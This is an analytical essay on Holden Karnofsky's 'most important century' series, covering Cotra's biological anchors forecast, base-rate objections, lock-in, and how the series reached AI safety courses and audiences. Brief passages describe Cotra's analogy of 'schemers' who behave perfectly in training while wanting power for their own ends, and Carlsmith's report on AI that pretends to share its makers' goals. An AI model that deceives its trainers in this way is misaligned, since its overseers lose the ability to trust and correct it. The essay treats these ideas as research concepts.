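Karnofsky didn't think anyone could predict when PASTA would arrive by watching AI become more impressive. *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* points out that computers played superhuman chess long before they could reliably tell a dog from a cat. AI researchers he knew disagreed about whether the same result was huge or trivial. He settled on computing power because he wanted an underlying quantity to track, like the temperature of water, which shows no bubbles at 150°F but will boil if it reaches 212°F.

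Karnofsky found Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which uses the biological anchors method, the most informative. *Forecasting transformative AI: the "biological anchors" method in a nutshell* explains the method for people without a technical background.

Cotra first estimates how large a model transformative AI would need. A neural network stores what it has learned in parameters, adjustable numbers that work a little like synapses, the connections between brain cells. Drawing on Joe Carlsmith's report about the brain's computing power, Cotra treats the human brain as a model with about 100 trillion parameters, because it has about 100 trillion synapses. GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known language model in 2021, had 175 billion parameters, which is less than 1 per cent of the human brain's total and about a sixth of a mouse's. Artificial networks may be less efficient than brains, so Cotra assumes that transformative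 AI would need a model ten times the size of the human brain.

The next step is to estimate the cost of training, which depends on the size of the model, the number of attempts it needs and the length of each attempt. A million tries at an hour-long task take 3,600 times as long as a million tries at a one-second task. But some long tasks can be broken into short ones. A system trained to add one good sentence to an unfinished essay can write a whole essay by repeating that step. It is much less clear whether original research can be broken up this way, and technical reviewers found this question the most contentious part of Cotra's analysis.

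Cotra then extrapolates from the cost of training existing models. If each attempt at a task took days, weeks or months of intensive thinking, training a model ten times the size of the brain would have cost about a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than all the wealth in the world.

That price should fall as chips improve and researchers learn to train models with less computation. Meanwhile, Cotra projects that AI companies' budgets for a single large model could grow to $1 trillion and beyond. Cotra's forecast is the date when the budget covers the price. For a $1 trillion budget to cover a price of a million trillion dollars, the price would have to halve about 20 times. That would take 40 years if the price halved every two years (a rate chosen only for illustration), or 20 years if it halved every year.

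Because every input is uncertain, Cotra repeats the calculation for different model sizes and kinds of task, and combines the answers. In one version, she sets the brain aside and estimates how much computation all the animals in history performed, as if engineers had to rerun natural selection. Karnofsky considers this version very conservative, but it gives about a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2100. The combined estimate is a more than 10 per cent chance by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2055 and about 80 per cent by 2100.

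There were few ways to test any of this in 2021. By Cotra's measure, large AI models before 2020 were about as big as a honeybee's brain, so Guille Costa, an Open Philanthropy intern, compared AI systems with bees. The AI systems seemed able to match the bees' most impressive abilities with about a thousand times less computation. If that result carried over to humans, Cotra's estimate of the computation needed for transformative AI would be much too high. But a bee does many things with one brain, while each AI system in the comparison did far fewer.

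### A bound or a best guess?

Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the method. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, an appendix from November 2021, he says that AI almost certainly won't arrive through one giant training run on very long tasks. He expects many narrower systems to spread through the economy, attracting money and data as they go. He also doubts that computing power is the only major obstacle, because finding a way to give a machine huge numbers of tries at scientific research could be prohibitively hard. But a breakthrough in design could also make most of the computation unnecessary.

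Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach about two weeks later. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), subtitled "The Trick That Never Works", opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 projected strong AI for about 2010. That failed forecast doesn't count fully against Cotra, because Moravec estimated when computers would match the brain's processing power, while Cotra adds the much larger amount of computation needed for training, which pushes the date back by decades.

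Karnofsky defends the method by saying it can set limits on the date even if it can't pick a year. He says that by 2060 we should be "swimming in compute", with enough for almost any training run anyone has thought necessary, and that researchers will have had 40 years to work on the other obstacles. He would therefore be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then. He would usually translate mild surprise into a probability of 60 to 65 per cent, but here he lowers it to 50 because he accepts that unusual claims carry some burden of proof.

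The best-known number in the forecast, 50 per cent, comes from Karnofsky's own sense of surprise, informed by Cotra's model and then marked down. The model didn't produce the number itself, though nobody had a better procedure. Karnofsky also says he could sympathise with estimates from 10 to 50 per cent for 2036, from 25 to 75 per cent for 2060, and from a third to 90 per cent for 2100.

"Bounding" is too strong a word for this, because cheap computing limits the date only if computing is the only thing missing, and he concedes that it probably isn't. The upper end of the range for 2036 is better supported, because if the long tasks matter, it is hard to see how anybody could afford the training by then.

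### The survey and the missing field

Karnofsky compared his odds with two other estimates. Tom Davidson made one of them while deliberately ignoring almost everything about how AI works. If all we know about the sun is that it has risen on each of N days, a rule that goes back to the French mathematician Laplace puts the chance that it fails to rise tomorrow at 1/(N + 2). The rule can be applied to AI by treating each year without human-level AI since 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, as another sunrise. After 65 such years, it gives a 1 in 67 chance of human-level AI in the next year and about 18 per cent over the next 15 years.

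Laplace's rule assumes an even chance of success in the first year, which is absurd for AI in 1956. Davidson adapted the method and also measured effort by researchers' time and computing power. His best guesses for artificial general intelligence are lower, at 8 per cent by 2036, 13 per cent by 2060 and 20 per cent by 2100. In *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?*, Karnofsky concludes from this that a few decades of failure are weak evidence against success in the next few. Even if you count humanity's attempts from the dawn of civilisation, a large share of the total research time and computation still lies in the coming decades.

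The other estimate came from a 2017 survey led by Katja Grace, in which 352 AI researchers estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their answers imply odds very close to Karnofsky's.

| Estimate | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, from the history of effort alone | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
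| Cotra, biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Karnofsky | over 10% | about 50% | about two-thirds |
| Range Karnofsky could sympathise with | 10–50% | 25–75% | 33–90% |

The researchers' answers were inconsistent, which makes the close match less reassuring. Some of them got a different version of the question, about when every occupation would be fully automatable, and their middle answer was about 2138 instead of about 2061. The middle answer for when machines could automate AI research was about 2104, more than 40 years after machines were supposed to do every task better than people. Karnofsky infers that the researchers weren't thinking very hard, and calls the survey consistent with his view but perhaps not very informative.

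Davidson's figures are below the bottom of Karnofsky's range at all three dates. Davidson deliberately left out the details of AI, so he wasn't presenting the figures as his full opinion. But a reader who finds Cotra's model too speculative to use would end up near Davidson's figures, and Karnofsky says he would struggle to understand that reader's view. Even the low end of his range depends on giving the model considerable weight.

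In *AI Timelines*, the last post of this group, Karnofsky acknowledges that no expert consensus supports or contradicts his claims, because they concern topics with no "field" of experts. Forecasting when transformative AI will arrive draws on machine learning, neuroscience, economics and history, and no job or degree covers the combination. He doesn't want to leave the forecast to AI researchers, because he thinks that would be like relying on solar-energy researchers or oil companies to forecast climate change.

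He had tried to make up for this by paying for reviews of the reports. Machine learning researchers reviewed Cotra's report, economists reviewed Davidson's on growth, and specialists in probability reviewed Davidson's on the history of AI. A group of outsiders later checked his summary as a training exercise. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* found his probabilities reasonable in light of the reports, and judged that credible experts had reviewed all but two of them. The exercise confirms that he represented the reports fairly, but it can't show that they are right, which is the more important question because most of them came from the organisation he ran.

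Karnofsky gives three reasons for acting before a field exists. Waiting for one could take too long, as it would have in the first weeks of COVID-19. Making the idea famous might bring out a devastating rebuttal, if somebody has one. And a person who always waits for a consensus will never be early to anything important. He accepts some risk of self-delusion in exchange for "doing the right thing when it counts most". The first reason is strong if the odds are anywhere near his. The third is a reason not to ignore the idea, but it applies to almost any neglected theory, so it can't make this one more probable.

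### Two meanings of "most important"

The forecast of transformative AI is only half of the series' headline claim. In the Cold Takes post *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, Karnofsky distinguishes two meanings of the series title.

In the first, this is the most important century for humanity, because humans as we know them stop being the main force in world events. Digital people, misaligned AI or something else takes over, and this is our last chance to shape how. If something like PASTA arrives this century, he puts the chance of that at 50 per cent or more. (Some past century, he adds, may have been the most important one for chimpanzees.)

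In the second, this century is the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy. Whatever takes over builds very stable civilisations that last for billions of years, and enough of their character is fixed before 2100. Karnofsky gives this at least a 25 per cent chance if PASTA arrives.

Multiplying each by his two-thirds chance of transformative AI gives:

- for humanity: 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, or about 33 per cent
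- for all intelligent life in the galaxy: 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, or about 17 per cent

In the burden-of-proof post, Karnofsky states the combined odds as 15 to 30 per cent "in one sense or another". Both ends are slightly below the products, which should be minimums because he says "at least" each time. He says he isn't trying to be precise, and rounding would explain most of the gap.

Timing could explain the rest, because the transition also has to happen this century, and PASTA in 2098 would leave two years for it. Counting only the 50 per cent chance of PASTA by 2060 gives 25 per cent in the first sense and 12.5 per cent in the second, so a range of 15 to 30 per cent is about right on Karnofsky's own assumptions. But the lowest and highest odds for 2100 that he could sympathise with give wider ranges, from 17 to 45 per cent in the first sense and from 8 to 22 per cent in the second.

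A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the arrival of transformative AI this century would not by itself make this century the most important one. If several more revolutions of the same size lie ahead, the odds of this being the most important century could fall tenfold, while what we should do now would hardly change. Karnofsky replied that PASTA could speed everything up so much that many of those revolutions would happen before 2100. He also defended the title as the best short way to convey the strength of his claim. On Cold Takes he calls it a "wake-up call", and says he would still think the series importantly right if something even more remarkable happened five billion years from now.

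### Lock-in

The second meaning requires lock-in, in which rulers or values stay fixed more or less for good. Otherwise, a later century could undo whatever this one decides. Karnofsky had discussed lock-in in part of a post on digital people. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, published on 11 November 2021, he calls that discussion "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report supports it.

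He asks why past emperors failed to keep things as they were. They died, and power changed hands. New generations grew up with different values. No government could watch everyone, and droughts or shortages upset their plans. Many governments also wanted to improve things, which meant changing them. Advanced technology could weaken all of these causes, especially in a society of digital people. Rulers could guard against slow drift by keeping several copies of anything important and restoring any copy that changed.

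The economist Robin Hanson had objected that societies would go on competing, so even a perfectly controlled state might have to change or lose to its neighbours. Karnofsky grants that technology doesn't obviously end this competition, but he offers three ways it might stop. A country that developed PASTA even a few months before its rivals could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead in science and take control. The great powers could divide up the galaxy by treaty. Or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack.

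He also argues that lock-in only has to happen once. A free society can abandon its freedom at any point while it lasts, whereas a few years under rulers who want permanence could be irreversible. The logic is sound, but on its own it only supports lock-in happening eventually, and the series's argument depends on it happening by 2100. If the chance were 1 per cent per century, lock-in would take about 69 centuries to become as likely as not. To explain how it could happen this century, he relies on digital people who run so much faster than we do that they could live through a great deal of history before 2100. The second meaning of the title therefore depends on a further technology arriving soon after PASTA.

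Karnofsky sketches three long-run futures. Governments might lock in whatever they like. Competition might continue and fill the galaxy with the most aggressive and hardest-working beings, which would also be a predictable outcome. Or life might stay open and changeable, perhaps because people took steps to keep it so. He suggests that even in the third case, this century would be the most important if it determined which future we got. This stretches the claim too far, because later centuries could still end an open future, and protections that could stop them for billions of years would themselves be a form of lock-in.

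If lock-in is impossible, he falls back on the first meaning: humans would still hand over to something very different, and would have only one chance to influence the handover. He thinks most of the spirit of the series would survive. The 33 per cent figure supports this, since it does not depend on lock-in.

### How low should the odds start?

The objection closest to Karnofsky's own long-standing doubts is a general one, unrelated to AI, that only one of a great many centuries can be the most important. In the burden-of-proof post, he estimates the odds. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on what counts as human. If our future is as long as our past, the chance that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. But he has also discussed civilisations that last for billions of years, or tens of millions of centuries, which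 would put the starting odds below 1 in 10,000,000.

The philosopher William MacAskill had developed the argument most fully. He first posted it in 2019 as *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, when, by his account, most longtermists gave the idea more than a 10 per cent chance. MacAskill (2020), *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, takes the phrase "hinge of history" from Derek Parfit, who thought humanity was passing through its most decisive period but never argued for it at length. MacAskill thanks Karnofsky among the people who most influenced the paper.

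MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much good someone can expect to do by spending a given amount directly at that time. This depends partly on what people know, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed all of later history, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time without being influential.

According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, he argues from base rates and from induction. If an enormous number of people will ever live, then before considering other evidence, we are very unlikely to be among the most influential. If influence has tended to rise as people learn more, it will probably keep rising after us. He concludes that our time may well be unusually influential, but that the claim that we live at the hinge of history is quite unlikely to be true.

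MacAskill's conclusion affects when a funder should spend. Money invested at 5 per cent a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so a patient donor should invest and let later people spend unless the present offers exceptional opportunities. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) replies that MacAskill's definition of influence is ambiguous in important ways, and criticises both of his arguments.

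Karnofsky answers that this is clearly not an average century. If civilisation has billions of years ahead of it, we are among the very first people, and the first people may well have unusual influence over what follows. He links to a reply to MacAskill that extends this argument. If about a tenth of everyone who has ever lived is alive today, being alive in the most important century is only about ten times as surprising as being among the first hundred billion humans. Nearly all of the improbability comes from being so early, which anyone who expects a long future has already accepted.

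He then calculates a new starting probability from either of two assumptions. One is that we will launch a galaxy-wide civilisation at some time in the next 1,000 centuries, and the other is that we have a 10 per cent chance of doing so in the next 100. The first treats filling the galaxy as certain. Both give each century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one in which the launch happens. He says this is still about a hundred times too low for his conclusion, but his estimate of 15 to 30 per cent is 150 to 300 times as high.

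Karnofsky adds other signs that the times are strange. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and it can't keep up this pace for more than about 80 more centuries. Spencer Becker-Kahn, who read drafts of the series while on a research programme in Oxford, argued that this isn't a valid way to raise the odds of transformative AI. To raise a low probability on the basis of some fact, one has to show that the fact makes the conclusion more likely. Becker-Kahn says Karnofsky never shows this for fast growth and transformative AI, and only piles up reasons to call the century special. An uncertain world doesn't help the forecast either, since uncertainty can delay AI as easily as hasten it.

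A commenter on Becker-Kahn's critique calculated that moving from 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 5 requires evidence about 2.5 million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Another commenter defended Karnofsky by arguing that humanity has had only about three centuries of rapid economic growth, and that if only those are counted, this century starts with quite good odds of being the most important.

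The choice of comparison does nearly all the work, as the same sum shows for each starting point:

| Which centuries count | Starting odds | Strength of evidence needed to reach 1 in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All centuries of a civilisation lasting billions of years | 1 in 10,000,000 | 2.5 million |
| Centuries that might launch a galactic civilisation | 1 in 1,000 | 250 |
| Three fast-growing centuries so far, plus 82 that could match them | 1 in 85 | 21 |
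| Three fast-growing centuries so far | 1 in 3 | none |

The three-century defence doesn't work. It leaves out every future century, although the claim is about all of time, and it assumes that growth is what makes a century important. Adding the 82 further centuries that could sustain today's growth fixes only the omission. Becker-Kahn is right that Karnofsky needed an argument connecting growth to AI at this point, and a list of remarkable facts can't replace one. The point about being early does remove most of the supposed improbability, provided that early generations have more influence than later ones. They might, because humanity still lives on a single planet and one disaster could end it. MacAskill's reason to doubt it is that later generations will know more.

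Karnofsky also replies that somebody has to live in the most important century, and that we should distrust any rule that would lead those people to deny it. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because a rule that is wrong for one century and right for ten million others is a very good rule unless that one error matters more than all the correct answers combined.

An Open Philanthropy review found one main period of inflated hopes for AI, from 1956 to 1973, while the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial software for narrow jobs. Sceptics often object that experts have repeatedly promised thinking machines, but a single failure is hardly enough to dismiss every later estimate. Karnofsky took the objection from steady economic growth more seriously, especially as a reason to doubt very early dates. He told a reader on the forum that, from economic trends alone, he might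 put the chance of a growth explosion this century at 5 to 10 per cent. Adding the evidence about AI brought his estimate above 50 per cent.

The forecast that transformative AI will arrive this century therefore needs only modest evidence. Davidson's 20 per cent by 2100 is a much better starting point than 1 in 10,000,000, because it concerns a technology that people are trying to build. Raising it to two-thirds requires evidence that is only about eight times more likely if transformative AI is coming this century than if it isn't. Cotra's model and the rapid growth of investment could plausibly provide that, even with large errors.

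Karnofsky's first meaning of "most important" adds less to his burden of proof than MacAskill's argument suggests. Humans can stop being the main force in the world for the first time only once, so the millions of centuries after that change can't be the most important in this sense. It is still uncertain whether PASTA would cause the change, and Karnofsky based his 50 per cent probability that it would on judgement rather than a model.

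The second meaning does compare this century with every later one, so the base rate applies to it in full, and only lock-in can rule those later centuries out. The part of the series that needs the strongest proof is therefore the part Karnofsky himself called hand-wavy. Somebody who finds lock-in by 2100 far-fetched can reject the 17 per cent figure and still accept both the AI forecast and the 33 per cent figure.

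## How the series reached newcomers and grantees (2021 to 2026)

In early 2022, the main introductory course on AI safety required students to read one post from the series, Karnofsky's summary of the biological anchors forecast. The posts on economic growth, digital people and lock-in weren't required. The whole argument was easy to find, because Karnofsky offered it in several formats, all but one of them free.

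### Formats and podcasts

The landing page on Cold Takes dates from 24 September 2021. It has a short summary with charts, and links to the posts in order. Readers can also download a PDF of just over 200 pages or listen to the whole series in four hours on a podcast app. A book version followed in 2022. The e-book files are free, and Karnofsky priced the Kindle edition at 99 cents, the lowest price allowed.

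The book's seven appendices come last, so someone reading the PDF from the beginning gets through about 170 pages before reaching either of the two posts in which Karnofsky describes a weak point in his argument. People who read the blog in September 2021 couldn't have seen those posts, because he hadn't published them yet.

Podcasts probably reached people who would never open a 200-page PDF. The long 80,000 Hours interview also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the title *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*. One commenter there cited a recent US government report on UFO sightings and suggested that aliens had already had their own version of Karnofsky's important century. The comment is relevant because Karnofsky assumes that intelligent life is rare, though unexplained sightings are poor evidence against that assumption.

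Ezra Klein interviewed Karnofsky for the New York Times that autumn, reaching an audience well beyond effective altruism. The Forum's reference page *Holden Karnofsky* dates the transcript to 5 October 2021, eleven days after the landing page. In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked about the series and about Karnofsky's record as a funder, including whether he regretted a $30 million grant to OpenAI. Years later, after Karnofsky had moved to Anthropic, Spencer Greenberg still titled an episode *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)*.

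### One post in the first week

Reading lists are better evidence than podcasts of what newcomers encountered, because organisers publish them and usually mark which items are compulsory. The most influential list belonged to AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course that began at Effective Altruism Cambridge, a local group in England. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, designed it, according to BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* (2023). BlueDot is a non-profit that grew out of the Cambridge group and took over the course.

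Ngo posted a new version of the curriculum on 20 October 2021, less than four weeks after Karnofsky's landing page went up. The latest round had drawn about 150 participants and 25 facilitators from around the world. Participants met each week in groups of four to six to discuss the readings for an hour and a half. The first week had four core readings, which Ngo expected to take 80 minutes in total. Karnofsky's post on biological anchors accounted for 30 of those minutes, more than any other reading. Cotra's full report is long and technical, so Karnofsky's half-hour summary was an obvious choice.

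Newcomers had few other introductions to choose from. *AI Governance Course*, which describes a companion course, says that no introduction to AI governance offered both breadth and depth to large numbers of people. Whatever these courses taught in the first week would therefore become common knowledge among people entering the field together.

Open Philanthropy staff wrote two other core readings in the 2021 version, Luke Muehlhauser's account of the organisation's grants for AI governance and part of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. That made only three out of about 28. But the sections Ngo chose from Carlsmith's report included the one on timelines, so the funder's staff had written both of the readings that dealt directly with when advanced AI might arrive.

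Someone who had taken the course earlier that year complained that the new readings assumed advanced AI would pursue large-scale goals. Ngo agreed and said he wasn't fully happy with any text on the question. He swapped Carlsmith's report into the list because he thought it explained the question better, a reason unconnected with funding.

The 2022 version of Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* kept Karnofsky's post as a core reading and added Cotra's guest post as an optional one. A note introduces PASTA as a concept closely related to artificial general intelligence, without some of the extra connotations. Ngo also asks groups not to spend too much time on timelines, since most of the course doesn't depend on them. He tells students that the biological anchors forecasts roughly match the 2017 survey of AI researchers, but leaves out how much the researchers' answers changed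 with the wording of the question. In one discussion prompt, similar to the Duplicator, he asks students how they would use an AI that does research as well as a top scientist, but 10 or 100 times faster and in thousands of copies.

### How the reading spread to other groups

Student groups often borrowed from Ngo's list or used all of it. In October 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism was pointing organisers to it, and to a version that let participants do all the reading during a two-hour meeting. TAISI, a student group in Toronto, described the curriculum for its autumn 2025 fellowship as almost a copy of BlueDot's alignment curriculum. One editor's choice of readings could therefore reach students in many cities whose organisers had never compared it with the alternatives.

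CUEA, the effective altruism group at Columbia University, wrote its own syllabus in 2022 or later. It required the biological anchors post before the first meeting, while the summary of the whole series and the post on expert opinion about timelines were optional. Opposing material included a sceptical talk by Ben Garfinkel and a document of counter-arguments with an estimated reading time of "5-300 min". These were optional readings for the second week, so a student who did only the required work would have read the forecast without them.

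MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers under experienced mentors, chose a different post, the one in which Karnofsky defines PASTA. This 13-minute post was the first reading for a series of weekly strategy discussions. MATS invited its scholars to these discussions in the winter of 2023–24 because the previous group had been much better at planning their research than at explaining what good it would do. MATS expected its scholars to have taken the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, so some of them had probably already met Karnofsky's forecast.

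The MATS questions were among the most critical in any of these courses. Scholars had to consider whether they disagreed with the forecasting models' basic assumptions as well as the numbers put into them. They also had to work out the premises of a later Karnofsky essay, on whether AI could defeat all of humanity, and judge how likely he was to have made a mistake. The optional readings included an argument that financial markets weren't pricing in transformative AI within 30 years.

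### Which posts lasted

The main course dropped Karnofsky's summary after about a year. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, from 2023, instead has the blogger Scott Alexander's review, "Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work", which covers Cotra's report and then Yudkowsky's attack on it. Students still learned about the same forecast, but they now read about the case against it too, which is better for anyone trying to make up their own mind.

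Mitchell Reynolds (2023), in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, gives the full list for the course early that year. Alexander's review is in the first week and Cotra's guest post is in the third. Cotra asks the reader to imagine being an eight-year-old who has inherited a fortune, has no trusted adult to turn to, and must hire somebody to look after the money. The candidates may be "saints", who really want to help, "sycophants", who want the child's approval whatever happens in the long run, or "schemers", who want the fortune for their own ends. All three could behave perfectly in an interview. Cotra argues that the people who train AI are in much the same position, because good behaviour in training can come from any of these motives.

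This analogy has stayed in use longer than most of the forecasts around it. Cotra's post is one of seven main readings in *Unit 2* of a later BlueDot Impact alignment course. Another is "How we could stumble into AI catastrophe", which Karnofsky wrote in 2023, after the series. His post on digital people is one of 20 optional items.

By then, teachers more often assigned Karnofsky's later essays on what to do about AI. Reynolds also recorded the readings for a BlueDot governance course in *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*. They include three of Karnofsky's posts from 2022 and 2023, on testing AI for safety, deploying it, and what AI companies could do to help, but nothing from the 2021 series. The 2023–24 MATS curriculum also includes two of his later pieces. One, on aligning transformative AI if it arrives very soon, takes 54 minutes, about four times as long as the post about PASTA.

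In May 2025, 80,000 Hours included the series in its list *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment*. The series was still on the list after a 2026 update, as the oldest item. The charity warns that some of the series is out of date and picks out four articles as still useful. Only one of these, Cotra's guest post, belongs to the 2021 series. The other three are follow-ups that Karnofsky wrote afterwards, so the charity is recommending his later writing more than the original argument.

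Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List*, from 2026, goes further and leaves out the series. The list comes from a four-week reading group that Redwood, an Open Philanthropy grantee, ran for strategy fellows, who spent up to eight hours a week on it. Karnofsky appears once, in an optional extract from an interview about whether anyone can trust an AI company. The week on timelines uses newer models of how AI might speed up its own development, and measures of how long a task AI can complete. Even Tom Davidson's later model of how quickly AI might take off is optional, with a note that newer work has partly replaced it.

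Some writing by Open Philanthropy staff remains on Redwood's list, including the summary of Carlsmith's long report on AI that pretends to share its makers' goals. The change therefore seems to reflect the age of the 2021 forecasts more than a turn against their source. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology student group MAIA, has made a similar shift. Its description of the session on timelines lists what drives larger AI systems, trends in their abilities, and the length of task they can handle.

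| Course or list | From the 2021 series | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, October 2021 | Biological anchors summary | Required |
| Ngo's 2022 version | Biological anchors summary | Required |
| | Cotra's guest post | Optional |
| CUEA, 2022 or later | Biological anchors summary | Required |
| | Series summary; post on expert opinion | Optional |
| Alignment course recorded by Reynolds, early 2023 | Cotra's guest post | Main list |
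| Governance course recorded by Reynolds, mid-2023 | None | – |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | Post defining PASTA | Main list |
| BlueDot Impact's later alignment course | Cotra's guest post | Main list |
| | Post on digital people | Optional |
| 80,000 Hours, 2025–26 | Whole series | One of 11 recommended works |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | None | – |

None of these courses required the posts on the galaxy's timeline, the Duplicator or the limits of economic growth. Students learned when transformative AI might arrive and why it might be hard to control, but they had to read on their own to learn why its arrival would make this the most important century.

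### The Rational Animations video

People who would never join a course could get the argument from YouTube. In July 2022, Rational Animations, a studio that makes animated videos about science and philosophy, released a long one based on the series. It is the clearest case of a single piece of outreach that combines Open Philanthropy's money, staff and ideas.

In November 2021, Open Philanthropy had recommended two grants to the studio, totaling $285,000, to pay for animating videos about AI, AI risk, rationality, effective altruism and transformative technology. It had invited applications for outreach projects aimed at "growing the community of people motivated to reduce global catastrophic risks". The grant description covers the channel's work in general, and nothing in it suggests that Open Philanthropy commissioned a video about Karnofsky's series.

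Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, wrote most of the script. Ajeya Cotra, who worked for Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, wrote several paragraphs while giving feedback. Karnofsky reviewed the script and suggested changes. The studio disclosed this when it posted the text on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Asking an author to check a summary of their work is normal, and it probably made the video more accurate, but it also means the video can't count as a second opinion.

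Barnett added a good deal of his own material. The video opens with Isaac Asimov's history of science and discovery, in which 553 of 694 pages cover the period since 1500. This vividly shows that change has sped up, though it partly reflects better records for recent centuries. The video then discusses two thinkers who failed to notice that they were living at the start of the industrial revolution. Adam Smith thought that nobody would ever completely abolish slavery, and Thomas Malthus expected population growth to end in famine. The examples show that long trends can break, but Barnett could also have picked people who predicted a break that never came, such as Heinz von Foerster, who predicted that the population would become infinite.

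To illustrate accelerating growth, Barnett uses a pile of gold that doubles at noon, 6 pm, 9 pm and 10.30 pm. The pile becomes infinite by midnight, though someone watching at 10.30 might expect only one more doubling by then. Barnett then gives Roodman's date of 2047 and tells viewers not to take it too seriously.

The script simplifies the series in important ways. It replaces PASTA with artificial general intelligence, the term Karnofsky had tried to avoid. It goes straight from the Duplicator to AI, skipping the post on digital people that came between them. It doesn't explain lock-in. It gives an estimate from Cotra's model, about a 50 per cent chance that training the relevant AI will be affordable by 2052, instead of Karnofsky's own odds.

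The video describes the survey of AI researchers more cautiously than some of the course material does. It warns that the answers depended heavily on the question's wording and that a significant minority of researchers doubted such AI would come soon.

### What viewers objected to

One viewer on the Forum loved the animation and said that, without it, they would have read the series months later or not at all. They had put off reading it because they expected to find it unconvincing, and the video left them just as unconvinced. They thought it skipped over how people and governments would react, and how a shortage of physical resources might slow the explosion once it had begun. They also asked what anyone should do differently if this were only the seventeenth most important century.

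The viewer's main complaint was about the step from "possible" to "likely". The video argues that human brains prove general intelligence is possible, so a computer should be able to match them one day. The viewer accepted this but saw no reason to expect it from the AI methods in use at the time. A defender quoted Karnofsky's argument that needing new breakthroughs doesn't make the forecast too early unless researchers couldn't achieve them within several decades. The defender added that a better method might bring the date forward. The viewer answered that breakthroughs could also take longer than the model allowed, for example if they depended on a much better understanding of the brain.

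The defender is right that the missing pieces don't rule out AI this century, and the viewer is right that they make any date less certain. But neither point helps much in choosing between 2050 and 2100, which is what the video's headline figure is about.

On the question about the seventeenth century, the defender said that ranking centuries affects whether donors should spend now or invest for later. The viewer doubted that anyone could know which century would need the money most. Another viewer lost track of the point about halfway through the video and thought it would have worked better as at least three shorter ones.

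The studio later received larger grants. In May 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended another $1 million for the same purpose. In February 2024, it announced a further €2.74 million (nearly $3 million) over two years. Good Ventures' *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2024)* (2024) lists half that sum, €1.37 million (about $1.5 million), after a change in January 2025. Counting the revised figure, the grants come to roughly $2.8 million, almost ten times the support the studio had received before it made the video. The grants show that Open Philanthropy valued the channel, but they funded all its work, so they can't measure how well one video persuaded people.

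### Exposure and changed minds

It is fairly easy to show that people in the field came across the series, but much harder to show that it changed their views, because many had chosen to take a course on AI safety or follow a channel about it and may already have agreed with its claims.

In 2020, before the series existed, Open Philanthropy surveyed up to 217 people about what had drawn them to work of this kind. Their answers are a useful baseline because all of them had found the subject without the series. Someone who read Karnofsky in 2022 and later joined the field might have done so anyway, through whatever had brought in the people before them. To measure the effect, a later survey would need to name the series and ask what respondents had believed before they read it.

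The unconvinced viewer shows that exposure can be a misleading measure of the video's influence. They already expected some form of transformative AI this century, and said they were questioning the arguments because they wanted better reasons than their trust in the movement's leading figures. A simple count would still include them among the video's successes, because they watched it, discussed it at length and were looking for a job in AI safety.

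The series is more likely to have influenced Reynolds, who took AGI Safety Fundamentals in 2021 and was a facilitator in 2022 and 2023. He writes that human intellectual superiority will largely fade by the end of this century, and that he bases his estimate of about 80 per cent for transformative AI by then mainly on Cotra's report. He also cites Karnofsky's estimate of two-thirds, and says that such forecasts should "bound our expectations" rather than give precise figures, which is very close to the title of Karnofsky's appendix on the subject.

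Reynolds evidently got the numbers and some of the wording through this body of work, and he passed them on to his readers. He doesn't say what odds he would have given before reading it. He had spent thousands of hours on AI and machine learning, so he may well have already expected dramatic progress and used Cotra's work to put a number on it.

He also recommends Karnofsky's post about the galaxy's timeline as the best answer to people who doubt that transformative AI will come this century. But Karnofsky doesn't argue in that post that it will come in any particular century, which Reynolds partly recognises when he says that a later date would make the matter less urgent. Reynolds's use of the post suggests that a reader can remember the series' most striking image and rely on it for a claim that needs support from the forecasting posts.

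Other participants describe the courses as useful but don't say they came away with new forecasts. One wrote on the Forum that the readings had taught them the vocabulary and the main threat scenarios, made them more confident about asking questions, and helped them notice when prominent people disagreed. The participant whose complaint led Ngo to add Carlsmith's report had assumed before the course that any superintelligent AI must pursue goals, but an essay by Ngo convinced them that this wasn't logically necessary. This is good evidence that an assigned reading can change a belief, but the essay wasn't Karnofsky's, and it made the participant less certain of one of the usual premises in the case for AI risk.

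The courses offered a chance for a better test. Students in 2022 read Karnofsky's summary of biological anchors, while those in early 2023 read Alexander's review, which included Yudkowsky's objections. If the organisers had asked both groups for their odds of transformative AI before and after the first week, they would have learned how far each reading moved the students and whether the objections made any difference. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two groups, would still have complicated the comparison, because it probably changed more people's timelines than any reading list did.

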